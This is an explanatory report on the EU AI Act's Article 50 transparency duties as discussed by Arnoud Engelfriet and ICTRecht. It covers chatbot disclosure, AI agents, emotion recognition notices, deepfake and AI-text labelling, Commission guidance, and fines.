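# Arnoud Engelfriet on the EU AI Act's transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and AI-generated content

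## Who is Arnoud Engelfriet, and what does Article 50 require?

Arnoud Engelfriet is a Dutch computer scientist and IT lawyer who writes and teaches about the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Article 50 sets out the Act's transparency duties. Organisations must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, mark AI-generated content with a signal that software can read, inform people when a system is analysing their emotions or physical traits, and label deepfakes (realistic but artificial images, sound or video) and some AI-written text. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

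Engelfriet has worked in computing and law since 1993, according to ICTRecht's profile *Arnoud Engelfriet*. ICTRecht is a legal consultancy in Amsterdam, where Engelfriet is Chief Knowledge Officer and leads the training academy. Engelfriet previously spent ten years as IP Counsel at Royal Philips and qualified there as a Dutch and European patent attorney. Engelfriet has blogged about IT law and technology every working day since 2007, lectures at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and started the CAICO course, which certifies AI compliance officers. ICTRecht has also tested four AI systems, now long out of date, on 75 legal questions. In the firm's press release, *AI faalt op basiskennis* ("AI fails on basic knowledge", February 2025), Engelfriet remarked that the systems made a striking number of subtle mistakes on basic questions.

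Engelfriet's main work on the Act is *The Annotated AI Act* (2024), a book that goes through the law article by article for practising lawyers. The bookseller Wristers lists the 2025/2026 edition, from October 2025, at 450 pages with 168 literature references. That edition came out before the European Commission had finished its guidance on Article 50 and before the EU changed some of the Act's deadlines. The fullest text on the current Article 50 from Engelfriet's firm, ICTRecht, is a blog post from the first week of August 2026, *Heads up! AI Act transparency obligations now in effect* (hereafter "the August post").

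The ICTRecht blog post uses the first person but has no byline, and the blog's index lists dates and titles without names. Engelfriet may well have written the post, but nothing published with it confirms that. This report therefore attributes its opinions to ICTRecht. None of them comes from the book's commentary on Article 50.

### Providers and deployers

The duties in Article 50 depend on whether an organisation is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

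The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) (the Guidelines), the official interpretation of the article, illustrates the roles with examples. A public authority that builds a chatbot in-house and runs it under its own name is a provider, as is a company that retrains somebody else's image generator and releases the result as its own. A media outlet whose editors use AI to help write their coverage is a deployer, but the individual journalists are not. A company that orders an advertisement from an agency and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. One organisation can hold both roles, for instance if it builds its own generator and makes deepfakes with it. The duties also apply to organisations based outside the EU if the output is meant for use inside it.

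The labelling duty mostly doesn't apply to private individuals. Someone who makes a deepfake for a family Christmas card doesn't have to label it, and neither does a private person who posts deepfakes on social media, although the provider of the tool must still mark the image. The exemption ends once the person regularly earns money from the activity. Platforms that merely host other people's content are not deployers, and the Commission only encourages them to preserve marks and labels. A fair amount of synthetic material can therefore circulate without anyone having a duty under the Act to label it.

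### The four duties

| Paragraph of Article 50 | Who owes it | To whom | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider | People who deal directly with the system | The system is meant to interact with people (a chatbot, voice assistant or AI agent), and it is not obvious that it is AI |
| 2 | Provider | Anyone who later meets the output, by way of software that can read the mark | The system generates or manipulates images, audio, video or text, beyond standard editing help |
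| 3 | Deployer | Everyone exposed to the system | Use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation |
| 4 | Deployer | The audience | The content is a deepfake, or is AI-generated text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, without human review and editorial responsibility |

More than one duty can apply to the same system. If a chatbot also makes pictures, its provider may have to give the notice in paragraph 1 and apply the marking in paragraph 2, and a business that uses it to make a deepfake must also label the deepfake. All four duties have an exception for law enforcement.

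ICTRecht introduces the list with a small slip. It writes that most of the duties fall on providers and that "one rests with deployers". Its own summary a few lines further down gives deployers both paragraph 3 and paragraph 4, which is what the Act does, so the split is two and two. One could even argue that deployers carry the longer list, since the Commission treats deepfakes and public-interest text as two separate obligations within paragraph 4. The slip matters a little because many readers of such a post will be deployers: marketing departments, say, that use an image generator and have never built one. (The Commission slips too. In its list of frequently asked questions, European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, one answer cites paragraph 2 for the chatbot duty, which is in paragraph 1.)

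Readers should take the same care with the post's closing advice that "many organisations" should equip their chatbots with a disclaimer and mark generated output. These duties fall on providers, which includes an organisation that has had a chatbot built and runs it under its own name. An organisation that uses a vendor's chatbot under the vendor's name doesn't have these duties, though it would still be sensible to check that the notice is there.

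ICTRecht calls the whole set "confusion-prevention duties" because, it says, they mainly serve to stop people being confused about whether something comes from a human or from AI. I think of this as a claim about the harm the duties are meant to prevent.

Someone who mistakes a chatbot for an employee, or a synthetic photograph for a real one, is wrong about the source, even if the content is correct. On this view, the only remedy Article 50 offers is a notice, and nobody has to make the content accurate or take it down. The think tank interface criticises this in its position statement, pointing out that a label shows users only whether content is AI-generated, and that harmless content gets the same label as a potentially misleading deepfake.

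The name is narrower than the official aims, which include reducing impersonation, manipulation at scale and fraud. It also fits paragraph 3 badly. Suppose a camera in a shop reads a shopper's face for signs of irritation. The shopper doesn't know what the camera is doing, but hasn't mistaken it for a human being. The Commission says the purpose of that duty is to make people aware of an intrusion on their privacy.

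### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as the face or voice. A biometric categorisation system uses such data to sort people into categories, such as age or gender. The definition excludes sorting that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons.

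The deployer must inform everyone exposed, including children, whether the system analyses them live or from recordings. The deployer only has to tell them that the system is operating. Article 50 does not require an explanation of why, although data protection law may. The deployer can also choose the form of the notice. The European Commission gives the examples of a pop-up before a computer game starts, telling players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions, and a notice at each entrance to an exhibition room where cameras assign visitors to age groups. The police exception is somewhat looser in paragraph 3 than in the article's other paragraphs, which require a law that explicitly authorises the undisclosed use. Under paragraph 3, it is enough that the rules on police powers permit it, with appropriate safeguards.

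ICTRecht warns that Article 5 of the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace and in education, and that disclosure does not make a banned use lawful. ICTRecht calls the ban outright, but Article 5 allows exceptions for medical and safety reasons. An employer who puts up a sign saying that software reads the staff's moods from their voices has met the terms of paragraph 3 but is still breaking the law. The Commission takes the same position in the Guidelines and extends it to discriminatory or intrusive uses that other EU law forbids.

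Outside work and education, emotion recognition counts as high-risk under the Act, and the Commission expects the notice to work alongside the stricter safeguards for high-risk systems. But the EU has just postponed those safeguards, by "a few more years" according to ICTRecht. Until they apply, the shopper in front of the camera is protected mainly by the notice and data protection law.

### When and how to inform people

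Under all four duties, the information must reach people clearly and distinguishably, no later than their first interaction or exposure. "Clearly" means that they can notice and understand it, and "distinguishably" that they can tell it apart from whatever surrounds it. ICTRecht stresses that a line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a notice behind several layers of menus.

"First" means first for each person. A chatbot should identify itself at least once at the start of every session, and a deepfake needs a label for every new viewer. People who start watching a video partway through miss a notice at the beginning, so where this is likely, the Commission also wants later notices if possible.

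ICTRecht also reminds readers to adapt the message to vulnerable groups such as children, older people and people with disabilities. For children, the Commission asks for engaging notices and simple wording in an official language of the country, among other things. For people with disabilities, organisations have to follow the accessibility law that already binds them, because Article 50 creates no new accessibility standard.

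### Dates, and the weight of the guidance

The rules were still changing shortly before they took effect, in what the law firm Reed Smith's *Always read the label* calls "a turbulent few months". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content came out on 10 June 2026 and the final Guidelines on 20 July. The Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, then amended the Act and delayed parts of it. According to *AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Houthoff, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before Article 50 began to apply.

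The Omnibus made one change to Article 50. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 got until 2 December 2026 to arrange the marking required by paragraph 2. That period is now over, and it never covered the other duties. An older chatbot that also generated images therefore had to identify itself as AI from August, even though its images could go unmarked until December.

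A deepfake made before 2 August needs no label afterwards. For text on matters of public interest, the rule depends on the publication date, so an article that AI wrote in July and a website published in September without human review needs a label.

The Guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, and the Commission describes its own text as a first interpretation that it may amend or withdraw. The Guidelines still carry weight in practice because they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes in *EU AI Act Update*. ICTRecht similarly treats them as 50-plus pages of interpretation to work with "for the time being". A company that disagrees with the Commission's reading can argue the point in court, at its own risk.

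Signing the Code of Practice, which the August post leaves out, is voluntary. The Code covers only the marking and labelling duties in paragraphs 2 and 4, and the common rule on timing and form. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have both assessed it as adequate. Supervisors will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may count that in their favour when setting fines. Organisations that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with those duties. The Commission suggests that they do a gap analysis against the Code's measures, and warns of more requests for information.

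### Supervision and fines

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the law firm Ploum's *Transparency requirements under the AI Act*, the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, does this in the Netherlands. It also shares the coordination of AI supervision with the Authority for Digital Infrastructure. Ploum adds that much will depend on whether member states give their authorities enough resources. The Commission's AI Office handles a narrower group, mainly companies that provide both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. Supervisors can act on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

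The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. ICTRecht's post gives both figures but does not explain which applies. For a large company, the maximum is the higher amount, so one with a turnover of 2 billion euros could be fined up to 60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, it is the lower amount, so an agency with an annual turnover of 4 million euros risks at most 120,000 euros rather than 15 million.

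## Is it workable to tell people they are talking to a chatbot?

Telling people is workable for an ordinary website chatbot, because the notice takes one sentence and the provider only has to write it once. Under Article 50(1), providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty is harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a hotel and may contact strangers to do so, and to conversations that pass back and forth between software and staff.

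In the August post, ICTRecht reads the "obvious" exception narrowly and wants the notice to appear in context, at first contact. It gives the example "Hello, I'm ICTRechtBot; I'm not a human!"

### Is one opening line enough?

It usually is. The European Commission expects a single prominent notice before the first exchange to suffice in most cases, as long as it makes explicit that the other party is artificial and not human. The ICTRechtBot greeting does that without using the term "AI". Calling the bot an "assistant" is too vague, and so is a general statement that services on the website use AI. A watermark that only software can read doesn't help the customer either. On the telephone, the system has to say aloud that it is AI, and a special tone alone is not enough.

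The Commission considers periodic reminders, in addition to a notice in the greeting, likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as health or financial advice, AI companions and complaint handling. Complaints are a large part of customer service, and a chat about delivery times can become a complaint as soon as the customer reports a missing parcel. The Commission doesn't say how often to repeat the notice, and it warns that people stop noticing banners they see too often. A small permanent "AI" badge next to the input field would probably solve most of this for text chats, but phone calls have no equivalent.

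The provider must also make sure that the system discloses what it is when someone asks or seems confused about it. This is harder than showing a fixed greeting, because people can ask in many ways and the system has to answer correctly each time.

NPO Radio 1's *AI-telefonist moet zich voortaan direct prijsgeven* ("AI phone operator must now identify itself at once"), published on the day the duty took effect, describes a dental practice in Rotterdam where callers have first reached "Eva", an AI receptionist, since the summer of 2025. The dentist was short of front-desk staff and developed Eva with the company Voicelabs from an existing assistant. Callers can still ask for an employee. If Eva only books appointments, one spoken sentence at the start should be enough to tell callers they are talking to an AI. The case for reminders becomes much stronger if Eva begins to advise a caller with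 toothache.

### Which systems have to identify themselves?

According to the Commission, a system falls under Article 50(1) only if it meets four conditions: it must be an AI system, it must be intended to interact (a two-way exchange), the interaction must be direct, and it must be with human beings. ICTRecht gives chatbots, voice assistants, AI agents and automated scanning gates as examples.

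| ICTRecht's example | AI system? | Two-way exchange? | Direct? | With people? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Yes, unless it only follows fixed rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| Voice assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| AI agent | Yes | Yes, if it can send messages and respond | Yes, even at the end of a chain of agents | Not if it deals only with machines | Usually covered |
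| Scanning gate | Depends on the software | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Probably not covered |

The first condition leaves a gap because a simple menu bot that returns fixed answers is not an AI system. Such a bot can call itself Lisa without any notice under Article 50. These bots may still be common. In EO's *Waarom zijn chatbots bij de klantenservice zo irritant* ("Why are customer-service chatbots so irritating"), the Dutch technology expert Danny Mekic describes a chatbot as pre-programmed with standard answers.

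On scanning gates, ICTRecht goes further than the European Commission, which gives automated access control by facial recognition as an example of a system that does not interact with people, because it only collects data. That example counts against ICTRecht's view, although one could argue that a gate interacts with a traveller by opening, since the Commission accepts physical actions as a form of interaction. ICTRecht doesn't explain what kind of gate it has in mind, and a gate that answered spoken questions would count as interacting with people. An operator who follows ICTRecht and puts up a sign loses very little.

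AI agents raise a more serious legal question. The Act covers systems "intended" to interact directly with people, but the Commission includes any agent *capable* of doing so during its work. Thibau Duquin and Frederiek Fernhout of the law firm Stibbe point out in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* that this goes beyond the Act's literal text. The Commission also wants agents to disclose whom they act for, while Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. A provider could contest both points in court.

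If the provider can't predict whether its agent will interact with people, the Commission wants the agent built and instructed to identify itself as AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely. This is easy in email, because the agent can sign every message as AI. But an agent that books a table through an ordinary web form may have nowhere to put the notice, even if a waiter then reads the booking.

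An earlier post, ICTRecht's *Transparency for AI agents*, also concludes that an agent that emails hotel owners must disclose what it is. In discussing Dutch contract law, ICTRecht adds that consumers who send an agent shopping don't have to tell the shop. That fits Article 50(1), which binds only the agent's provider.

### When is it obvious?

A provider does not have to tell people that they are dealing with AI if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would realise it. The provider first has to work out who is likely to use the system, including people outside the target group, and then consider what an average member of that audience would notice. The European Commission limits the exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game if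 all players can tell that it is AI. A helpdesk chatbot does not qualify if users may take its replies for human ones.

Systems open to the public will rarely qualify for the exception for obvious interactions, because their audience usually includes children, older people or people who know little about AI. The Commission rejects the exception where the interaction is less obvious to such users. It also rejects the argument that everyone knows chatbots exist, since people who know this may still not recognise one. There is no exception for art or satire, as Duquin and Fernhout note, although artistic deepfakes are subject to lighter rules. The exception for law enforcement doesn't cover police chatbots that the public can use to report crimes.

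ICTRecht's own posts don't quite agree here. In the earlier one on agents, ICTRecht gives "Chatbot Alex", which answers frequently asked questions with standard replies, as a clear example of an obvious bot. Under the Commission's reading that is doubtful for a bot open to the public, and the August post's narrower view is the safer one to follow. (If Alex merely selects fixed replies by simple rules, it may be exempt because it isn't AI in the first place.)

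Duquin and Fernhout would also treat a clearly labelled chatbot interface as obvious, but by adding the label that makes it obvious, the provider has in effect already given the notice. The exception therefore saves very little work for a public chatbot. A provider who relies on it has to assess the audience and be able to defend the conclusion, which is more work than writing the greeting.

### A webshop with a bought-in chatbot

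Suppose a webshop buys a chatbot, names it Lisa, puts the shop's own logo on it and lets it pass difficult questions to staff.

The shop first has to find out who the provider is. The shop is clearly the provider if it had the bot built or retrained an existing bot, though the existing bot's supplier remains responsible for the original system. If the shop takes a standard product and changes only the name and colours, the answer is less certain. The European Commission treats a company as the provider if it sells a chatbot under its own name for businesses to use without modification. Customers of the rebranded bot see only the shop's name, but the shop neither developed the bot nor had it developed, so the supplier probably remains the provider.

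Even then, most shops will give the bot their opening hours and returns policy, and whether that counts as modifying the system is debatable. Either way, a sensible shop will check that the greeting is there and agree in the contract that the supplier will keep it working. Duquin and Fernhout likewise expect that deployers may need to cooperate to make the notice effective.

When the customer opens the chat window, the first message should say something like "I'm Lisa, the shop's AI chatbot". A greeting like "Hi, I'm Lisa, your assistant" next to a photograph of a smiling woman would not be enough. If the customer asks whether Lisa is a real person, the chatbot has to say no.

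When an employee takes over, Article 50(1) doesn't apply to the replies that the employee writes, but the notice remains necessary for the part that Lisa handled. The shop has no duty under this paragraph to announce the employee, though it would be wise to do so, since the customer will otherwise assume that Lisa is still answering. If Lisa later resumes the conversation, it should identify itself again, because the customer could easily mistake it for the employee. Some customers never reach an employee. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Dutch authorities warn firms over 'annoying' chatbots*, the Dutch data protection authority found that companies often redirect dissatisfied customers to another chatbot. If that second bot is a separate AI system, it needs its own notice.

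The hardest case is an employee who forwards AI-drafted text. No notice is necessary if staff have properly reviewed the text, send it themselves and are the customer's main contact. The mere possibility of human review is not enough. Duquin and Fernhout conclude that an employee can't simply copy and paste the AI's suggestion. They compare this with the requirement of meaningful human involvement in the automated decisions rule of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but call the analogy imperfect. The GDPR rule concerns who determines a decision, while Article 50(1) concerns who the customer is talking to.

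An employee who reads the draft, corrects the delivery date and sends it has presumably reviewed it, while one who handles six chats at once and clicks "send" after two seconds has not. The line between them is hard to draw, and a supervisor would struggle to check. Another problem is that the duty binds the provider, but the quality of the review depends on the shop's staff, whom an outside supplier never sees. The supplier could have the software label every draft that an employee sends unchanged. Some properly reviewed replies would then carry an unnecessary label, but this does little harm.

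### Typing dots, and the way to a human

ICTRecht's *Responsible use of AI chatbot for customer service*, which like the August post has no byline, recommends more than the legal minimum. ICTRecht wants the bot to disclose what it is at the start and throughout the conversation, and to have "AI" or "Chatbot" in its name. It also advises against typing dots, sighs and other imitations of a person. Aleid Wolfsen of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the data protection authority, told EO that typing dots and artificial delays are misleading.

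Article 50(1) doesn't forbid human names or typing dots, though they make it harder to argue that the bot is obviously AI. The advice to avoid them is still easy to follow, since a neutral "loading" sign shows the customer just as well that an answer is coming.

In a joint statement of 2 October 2025, the AP and the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) reported a rapid rise in complaints and asked the European Commission to add clear rules on chatbot design to the transparency duties (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP and ACM*, 2025). They also called on organisations to make chatbots recognisable, prevent incorrect or evasive answers, and always offer people the chance to speak to an employee. The final Guidelines only partly meet the request for design rules. They rule out vague or human-like signals as a form of notice, but a bot that has properly identified itself can still have a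 human name such as Lisa.

Article 50(1) entitles customers to know that Lisa is software, but not to speak to an employee, which is governed by other laws. The law firm Boels Zanders explains in *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots* (2025) that the Dutch Civil Code requires online businesses to offer direct means of contact and to give consumers their contact details before concluding a contract. The Digital Services Act, the EU law on online intermediaries, goes further by requiring marketplaces and social media to let users choose a means of communication that is not fully automated. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects the planned Digital Fairness Act to make the rules clearer for other companies.

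Consumer law can also require disclosure where Article 50(1) does not. If a company sells a subscription to an AI companion or a virtual coach, the use of AI may be an essential characteristic of the service. If so, the company has to mention it before the sale, even if it would be obvious in use.

A poll by the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond suggests that customers' main problem with chatbots is getting help, which a notice that the bot is AI would not solve. Hart van Nederland's *Consumenten klaar met chatbots* (2026) ("Consumers fed up with chatbots") reports that almost 90% of more than 10,000 respondents disliked chatbots. Of those who had used one, seven in ten got no answer to their question, and many then found it difficult or impossible to reach an employee. Companies have had to display an email address and telephone number prominently on their websites since May 2022,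 but the Consumentenbond says that many don't. The respondents came from the organisation's panel, which may attract people with complaints.

The two regulators have been working on joint guidelines for chatbots in public and private services. They took comments until 17 May 2026, and the ACM expected a final version in the autumn. On 30 November they reported that the quality of chatbot service often falls short, according to Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026). Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* (2026) ("Stuck in the chatbot?") reports their view that people must always be able to reach a real person.

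## How much content must be labelled as a deepfake?

The European Commission reads the AI Act as requiring a label on a good deal of ordinary marketing material, including pictures not made to deceive. The labelling duty in Article 50(4) depends on the Act's definition of a deepfake, which covers much more than faked speeches by politicians. ICTRecht's main point in its August post is that the duty is broader than readers might at first think.

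The post gives four reasons: a deepfake need not show a person, realistic but invented subjects count, the maker's intentions don't matter, and advertising and corporate content are covered. All four agree with the final Guidelines. But the second depends on a contestable reading of the law, and the post leaves out most of what the Commission exempts. Its closing advice to label marketing materials "containing AI-generated imagery" is therefore too broad.

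### The definition, piece by piece

The Act defines a deepfake as an image, sound recording or video that AI has generated or manipulated and that meets two conditions. It must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and it must be something that "would falsely appear" authentic or truthful to someone who sees or hears it. Text has its own rule, discussed below.

The resemblance must be appreciable, which the European Commission takes to mean a high level of similarity, judged partly by the subject's distinctive features. An exact copy isn't necessary, and a cloned voice can be enough. "Objects" include buildings and consumer goods, "entities" are animals and other living things, and "events" can be as ordinary as someone providing a service. So ICTRecht is right that a deepfake need not show a person. Zolynski (2026), in *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*,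 likewise calls the definition very comprehensive.

"Authentic" and "truthful" are alternatives. Content is authentic if it was made the way it appears to have been made, and truthful if what it shows is correct. A synthetic video of a director reading out the real annual figures is truthful but not authentic, so it can still be a deepfake.

ICTRecht says that intent to deceive is irrelevant. The test is objective and depends on the message, the setting and what the audience expects. The Commission is stricter about deepfakes than about chatbots, where it asks what an average person would notice. For deepfakes, it can be enough that the content would mislead one part of the foreseeable audience, such as children or older people. But the deployer doesn't have to consider everyone who might eventually see it. For example, a company that shows a video only in its staff newsletter need not assume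 that the general public will watch it too.

Whether content counts as a deepfake can also depend on what its audience expects. Cinemagoers expect special effects and artificial backgrounds, so these are unlikely to count, but a de-aged actor or a digital replica of a dead one probably does. Minor edits such as correcting colours, reducing noise or removing a passer-by from the background are also generally exempt, though heavier edits to the background of a news photograph may not be.

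Before the Guidelines existed, Meding and Sorge (2024) argued that the Act's definition was not specific enough, and that telling real from synthetic images is difficult even in computer vision. The Guidelines help by listing examples of what does and does not count as a deepfake, but deployers must still assess each case themselves.

(The August post also says that the content "could" falsely appear authentic, where the Act says "would". The Commission itself writes of a capacity to potentially deceive, so the difference may not matter to a supervisor, but it might to a court.)

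### Does an invented person count?

According to ICTRecht, a realistic image of a person who does not exist can be a deepfake. This is the hardest of its four grounds to defend, because the Act refers to "existing" persons.

Härting, a German law firm, described the question as disputed before the final Guidelines came out. A faked video of the German Chancellor is clearly a deepfake, and so is a picture of an invented demonstration in front of the Brandenburg Gate, since the gate is real. The dispute concerns content such as AI-generated fashion models in an online shop, virtual influencers who aren't based on a real person, and podcast conversations between two people who don't exist.

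The wording of the definition supports the narrow reading. AKD's *The AI host of Kids Top 20* (2026) applies this reading to a Dutch television show for children aged 6 to 12 that had just introduced an AI-generated presenter. The law firm concludes that, strictly speaking, she falls outside the definition if she is entirely fictional. The European Broadcasting Union and seven other media associations likewise objected in their *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026) that the Commission's draft Guidelines treated "existing" as if it meant "realistic".

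The broad reading also arguably makes the word "existing" nearly redundant, because the requirement of a false appearance already excludes most unrealistic content. The law firm Lewis Silkin comes close to conceding this in *The new AI labelling rules for deployers in the advertising supply chain* (2026). It observes that, because the first half of the test is so broad, the outcome will often depend on whether the content falsely appears authentic.

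The best argument for the broad reading is that the Act aims to prevent deception. In *Vermelding gebruik AI bij AI-gegenereerde content* ("Disclosing the use of AI in AI-generated content"), the Dutch lawyers Klopper and Visser (2024) consider it quite defensible that a photorealistic picture of a non-existent person counts if it gives the impression that the person exists. Such a picture can deceive the public just as easily as one of a real person. They accept that this reading covers fairly innocent material, such as an invented person in a toothpaste advertisement. The wording doesn't rule out their reading either. The Act requires content to resemble "existing persons" but doesn't say it must depict a particular one, and a realistic invented face does resemble existing people in general.

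The final Guidelines adopt the broad reading, under which the subject need only resemble someone or something that exists, can plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed, because such content can be a major source of deception. AKD had quoted nearly the same words from the draft, so the objections changed little on this point. However, the final text takes a more contextual approach to whether content would falsely appear authentic, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*.

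The broad reading suits the purpose of the article, but it takes the word "existing" loosely, and the Court of Justice could still reject it. A company that leaves its invented models unlabelled is relying on the Court to do so. Härting's advice to label them to be on the safe side is sound, though its test of what an "average viewer" would believe is too lenient by the Commission's standard. The presenter of Kids Top 20 probably counts as a deepfake now. AKD itself thought it would be far from obvious to her young viewers that she was fictional.

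### Five examples

The classifications below follow the Commission's own examples.

| Content | Deepfake? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI product photo that makes the product look better than it is | Yes | The product exists, and the picture can mislead buyers about it |
| Real car against an AI-generated background | Usually not | The advertisement shows the car as it is, and the background only sets the scene |
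| AI avatar of a CEO congratulating the staff | Yes | It resembles a real person, who never gave the speech |
| Realistic synthetic influencer testing a real product | Yes | The influencer could plausibly exist, and viewers may believe that the test took place |
| Dragon | No | Dragons don't exist in nature, and the picture has no potential to mislead |

Product photos are the most awkward of these in practice. The Commission includes images that make a product look "more appealing" than in real life, as many advertising photos do. It also says that correcting colours, rearranging existing products or rescaling images is likely to have only a minor effect. A restaurant that uses AI to brighten a photo of its hamburger should therefore be fine, but one that uses AI to generate a thicker hamburger needs a label. Many pictures will fall between these two. A label may also not be enough, because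 advertising law applies separately. Klopper and Visser write that when AI images exaggerate what a cosmetic product does, a disclaimer may not remove the deception.

The car loses its exemption if the background misleads people about what the car is like or can do. A small city car shown halfway up a rocky mountain track might be an example.

The avatar video must be labelled even though the CEO approved the script and only employees see it. Unlike the duty for text, the deepfake duty doesn't depend on publication. If the avatar also answers the employees' questions, its provider has to meet the chatbot duty as well.

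An advertiser that uses a synthetic influencer may gain little from even the narrow reading of "existing". The influencer is invented, but the product exists and nobody tried it out on camera.

The August post lists "dragons, elephants, driving cars" as fantastical content, but the Guidelines list elephants driving cars. The stray comma changes the rule, because an AI picture of an ordinary elephant resembles an existing animal and can be a deepfake. A fantastical picture doesn't become a deepfake just because it includes a real landmark. For example, the Commission exempts a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

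The examples support ICTRecht's claim about advertising and corporate content, which many marketing departments may have missed. They also show why marketing departments shouldn't label everything made or edited with AI, since one of the Commission's examples is an advertisement in which mice argue about cheese, and it needs no label.

### Films, satire and commercials

A lighter duty applies if the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work. The deployer must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't get in the way of enjoying the work. The Commission gives the examples of a film with a de-aged actor, music in the style of an existing artist and a humorous picture criticising a politician's decisions. (Klopper and Visser suspected that the Dutch word *analoog* here meant the opposite of digital. The Commission explains it as works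 that share core traits with the other categories.)

ICTRecht suggests that a subtle mention in the end credits may suffice, and Klopper and Visser also named the end credits as an option. This is doubtful under the final Guidelines, because the general rule on timing still applies and the end credits come after viewers have first seen the deepfake. The Commission says that the timing should take account of the special position of artistic works, so it could still be argued that the end credits are enough. A line in the opening titles avoids the problem.

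Commercials rarely qualify because of the word "evidently", which means the audience must be able to tell what kind of work it is watching. Ambiguous content gets the ordinary label. The Commission also excludes content that is exclusively informative or commercial, such as a teleshopping-style video in which simulated people demonstrate a product. If a work is both informative and creative, it counts as informative.

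Sources differ on when advertising qualifies for the lighter regime. ICTRecht writes that a commercial with a fictional setting doesn't automatically qualify if its commercial nature predominates. VIA Nederland, the Dutch advertising association, told agencies in September 2026 that the lighter regime will not apply to creative advertising messages, according to PPC Land's *Dutch trade body maps 4 AI disclosure triggers for ad agencies*. The Commission accepts that an advertisement may be evidently creative or fictional in specific situations. A long Christmas commercial that tells an invented story and shows the brand only at the end might be an example. But the agency would have to defend that choice and would gain only a less conspicuous label, so VIA Nederland's rule is more practical.

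As with emotion recognition, disclosure doesn't make an unlawful use lawful. PPC Land mentions that Italy's data protection authority, in a decision on synthetic depictions of the journalist Enrico Mentana, found that disclosure did not remedy the harm.

### Text on matters of public interest

The duty for text is much narrower and covers only text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of readers can access it, so an article behind a paywall counts but a message on a company intranet doesn't. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and economic or cultural developments that merit public debate.

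The Commission's examples of text covered by the duty are an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, a listed company's reports for investors and a storm warning on a weather institute's social media page. Fantasy novels and ordinary advertising copy are not covered. Advertising copy that makes claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability may be, which a marketing department could easily overlook.

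The duty doesn't apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone bears editorial responsibility for it. Klopper and Visser expected that newsrooms would rarely have to disclose their use of AI, because most news undergoes at least some editorial control. The Commission has since set a stricter standard, under which the reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check or a quick approval doesn't count, and if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

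Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures for this. A company blog probably can't use the exception if a marketing assistant only skims the AI's draft, but it needs the exception only if the subject is of public interest.

Deepfakes have no such exception. If a newspaper properly checks both an AI-drafted article and the realistic AI picture above it, the picture still needs a label.

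### How much work is it?

ICTRecht advises organisations to map where they generate, share or publish AI content. This is a sensible start, but it doesn't establish which content is a deepfake. That depends on the individual image and its audience, which is why Lewis Silkin tells advertisers and agencies to decide asset by asset. VIA Nederland's routine for campaigns is more useful for daily work. Agencies determine their legal role, look at what the AI is doing, check whether viewers could be misled, record who reviewed the output, and then decide on disclosure.

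Agencies and their clients also need to agree on who applies the label. Lewis Silkin argues that a client who sets the rules for using AI and signs off the final version may be a deployer alongside the agency. It recommends dividing the work and the risk by contract.

Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* explains that, under the Code of Practice, the label should be clearly visible, contain the letters "AI" and be embedded in the image or video where practicable. A video should show it at the beginning, after interruptions such as advertising breaks, and at regular intervals where possible. Text should have it at the top or near the headline, and audio should start with a short audible disclaimer.

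The EU also offers free icons for AI-generated and AI-modified content, as well as a basic "AI" sign to which deployers can add an interactive layer with more information. An audio version is still to come. The icons are optional, and using one doesn't prove compliance. Deployers can also use a large platform's labelling tool if the label is clear enough. The provider's machine-readable mark doesn't replace the deployer's label.

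Lost sales may be a bigger burden for advertisers than the work of labelling. Digiday's *The ad industry has an AI label problem* cites research from NYU Stern and Emory University suggesting that disclosing AI use can make an advertisement up to 31.5% less effective. The effect will presumably vary a lot between products, but it gives advertisers a reason to label only what they must, and to argue that their invented models don't "exist".

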